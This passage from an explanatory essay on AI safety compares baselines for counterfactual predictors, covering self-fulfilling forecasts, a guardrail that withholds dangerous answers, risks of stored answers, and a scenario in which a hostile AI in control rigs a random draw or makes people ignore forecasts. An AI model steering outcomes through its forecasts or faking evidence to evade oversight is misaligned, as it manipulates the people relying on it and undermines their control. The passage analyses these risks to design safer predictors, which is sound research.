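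Customers could also bring back the pressure toward self-fulfilling forecasts if they keep buying from whichever company's published forecasts come true, and that company builds its next predictor from the successful one. Under the paper's rules, developers may not select later predictors by the results of deployment, but a company facing competition might do so without calling it training.

Stored answers pose a separate risk, even when the predictor is honest and has no interest in the outcome. It may accurately describe a security flaw in an answer that the guardrail withholds, and a thief may later find that answer in the log. The argument from thousands of coordinated errors doesn't address this risk, because one accurate answer is enough to cause harm. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a statement from the nonprofit behind the paper, acknowledges that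 the safety argument doesn't by itself cover deliberate misuse or one-off honest mistakes.

Consequence-invariance doesn't determine which world a forecast describes, either. A company's expected profit may be 10 if nobody sees a forecast and 13 if people read a forecast of 10. Both figures are correct, and an honest predictor will give whichever one it is asked for.

### A world in which nobody listens

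If a predictor is asked what would happen without its forecast, it needs a reason why the forecast is missing. Otherwise, *Conditioning Predictive Models* warns, the predictor may treat people's unlikely decision to ignore a powerful predictor as evidence that a deceptive AI is in control.

Suppose the model starts with a probability of one in 10,000 that a hostile AI is in control and would make people ignore the forecast. If people otherwise ignore one forecast in 1,000, the same calculation as for the faked disaster reports puts the probability of hostile control, given that the forecast is ignored, at 0.0001/(0.0001 + 0.9999 × 0.001) ≈ 9%. A model that assumes its forecast is ignored would then include that 9% chance in its forecast, although the person asking meant an ordinary year.

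A random draw gives the model a harmless explanation for a hidden forecast. If the draw hides one forecast in ten and the model treats the draw as certain to be fair, the probability of a hostile AI stays at one in 10,000. But a hostile AI could have faked the evidence of a fair draw. If the model assumes that such an AI would always rig the draw to hide the forecast, the probability rises to about 0.1%. Under the same assumption, a draw that hides only one forecast in 1,000 brings the probability back to 9%.

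How often the draw hides an answer therefore matters here, although it didn't affect the best answer in Armstrong and O'Rorke's formula, which assumes that the draw is fair. Frequent hiding is safer for a predictor that has to infer the state of the world from the fact that its answer went unread.

A very rare draw causes another problem. *Conditioning Predictive Models* points out that people in the predicted world may notice that something extremely unlikely has happened and take it as evidence that they are living in a simulation. They might then behave strangely, and the forecast would reflect that. A draw that comes up one night in ten would avoid this problem because it wouldn't surprise anybody.

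The 2026 paper avoids this chain of inference by treating the output as an intervention. The supposition "the system outputs noprediction" sets what people see but gives no evidence about why the system produced that output. Bengio and colleagues require the supposition to change the predictor's beliefs about the future without changing its beliefs about the past. The probability that a hostile AI is already in control would therefore stay at one in 10,000.

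In theory, this is the cleanest solution, but the predictor has to learn to interpret suppositions that way. The paper suggests training it on artificial examples of interventions and on small, deliberately created cases in which a forecast affects its own outcome. It reports no experiment on whether this works. People in the imagined future also don't know that the output was set by hand, so they may still draw conclusions from the silence.

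### When the predictor leaves itself out

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed the milder assumption that the system's output is immediately deleted. As an alternative, they suggested assuming that people take some predefined precaution whatever the output is. For example, a hospital could ask how many patients will fall ill if it follows its standard infection plan regardless of the forecast. This is often more useful than asking what would happen if the forecast were deleted, because the hospital has to do something in any case.

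A more drastic option is to suppose that the predictor doesn't exist at all. One objection to the 2025 proposal is that this describes a subtly different world. The predictor's electricity and chips would be used for other things and its staff would have other jobs, which would affect the economy and the weather.

How much this matters depends on how much AI use we imagine removing. Removing a single forecast would save about 0.8 watt-hours by the earlier estimate, and the resulting change in the weather is too unpredictable to alter anyone's expectations. Removing all AI would free about 0.5% of the world's electricity, which could noticeably change a forecast of power prices.

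The objection is therefore strong against a baseline with no predictor, but weak against one in which the predictor skips this question tonight, because the machines and staff are still in place. The second baseline is also consistent with the predictor's information about the world, since computers do sometimes skip a job.

### What people see instead

A company could also replace the answer with a fixed message. Readers would then see the same words whatever the predictor computed, but those words could still affect them.

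Whether publishing a forecast raises or lowers profit depends on what would have happened otherwise. The same company earns 7 + 0.6y if people read a forecast of y, so publishing the honest forecast of 10 gives a profit of 13, which is 3 more than if the forecast were left unread. If the company would otherwise have published last year's figure of 8, the profit would have been 11.8, so the honest forecast adds 1.2. If last year's figure was 12, the profit would have been 14.2, so the honest forecast reduces it by 1.2.

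The word "noprediction" is a fixed message only if the predictor always abstains. Under the guardrail, people see it when the predictor predicts that an answer would be dangerous, so whether it appears depends on the answer, and seeing it can alarm them.

In Heitzig's proposal, the baseline affects the answer. His oracle reports a range of probabilities, and it starts the calculation from a baseline, which is the probability if it refused to answer. If people react smoothly to forecasts, and a range never provokes a stronger reaction than the single values in it would, the range runs from that baseline to a self-fulfilling forecast. The oracle finds this forecast by working out what would happen if it published the baseline, then what would happen if it published that result, and so on until the number stops changing.

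In his example of a founder who asks about her startup, forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each come true. If the chance of success after a refusal is 40%, publishing 40% would lower it to about 31%, and repeating the step brings it down toward 10%. The range is then 10% to 40%. If investors took a refusal as a good sign and the chance was 85%, the same procedure would lead up to 90%, and the range would be 85% to 90%. (Heitzig's own calculation also lets vague answers unsettle the founder, which breaks the second condition and produces a more ragged set.)

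Whether the founder receives a gloomy or a cheerful report therefore depends on how people would have reacted to silence, which has little to do with the quality of her business.

### One baseline for each decision

The sensible baseline for counting harm is what would happen if the people in charge decided the other way. They make at least three decisions about an answer, and we can split the invented numbers from the guardrail example among those decisions.

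| Decision | Probability of disaster before | Probability after | Increase in log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute the answer, then erase it at once | 0.001 | 0.0012 | 0.18 |
| Keep it in a log instead of erasing it | 0.0012 | 0.004 | 1.21 |
| Release it instead of withholding it | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.22 |

The three increases add up to 1.61. Most of the danger here comes from keeping the answer, a decision that the guardrail doesn't examine. A company could apply the same formula to that decision by asking the predictor for the probability of harm if the answer stays in the log and if it doesn't. With other numbers, releasing the answer could be the main danger, and for a harmless profit forecast all three increases might be close to zero.

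No single baseline suits all three of the uses introduced earlier: counting harm, removing the reason to steer, and forecasting the world that the person asking has in mind.

| Baseline | Removing the reason to steer | Forecasting the intended world | Counting harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never computed | More than necessary, since existence effects give no reason to steer | Suits "what if nobody had asked?", if the predictor only skips the question | Suits the decision to run the predictor |
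| Truly erased | Works as a supposition, but a real grader needs the answer until it has scored it | Close to "never computed" if few people know of the answer | Suits the decision to keep the answer |
| Unread | Works if the answer is unlikely to leak before scoring | Depends on why nobody reads it | Suits the decision to release the answer, but leaves out the risk of storing it |
| Replaced by a fixed message | Works if the message never depends on the answer | Describes people's reaction to that message | Suits a choice between the answer and that message |
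| Hidden by a random draw | Works if the answer can't affect the draw or leak | Suits "what if we don't see the forecast?" | Leaves out the same risk as "unread" |

For a counterfactual oracle, the random draw is the best baseline for the first two uses. A predictor with consequence-invariant training doesn't need a baseline for the first use, so its users can choose the supposition that fits their question. None of the five baselines suits the founder, who wants to know her chances after everyone has read the forecast.
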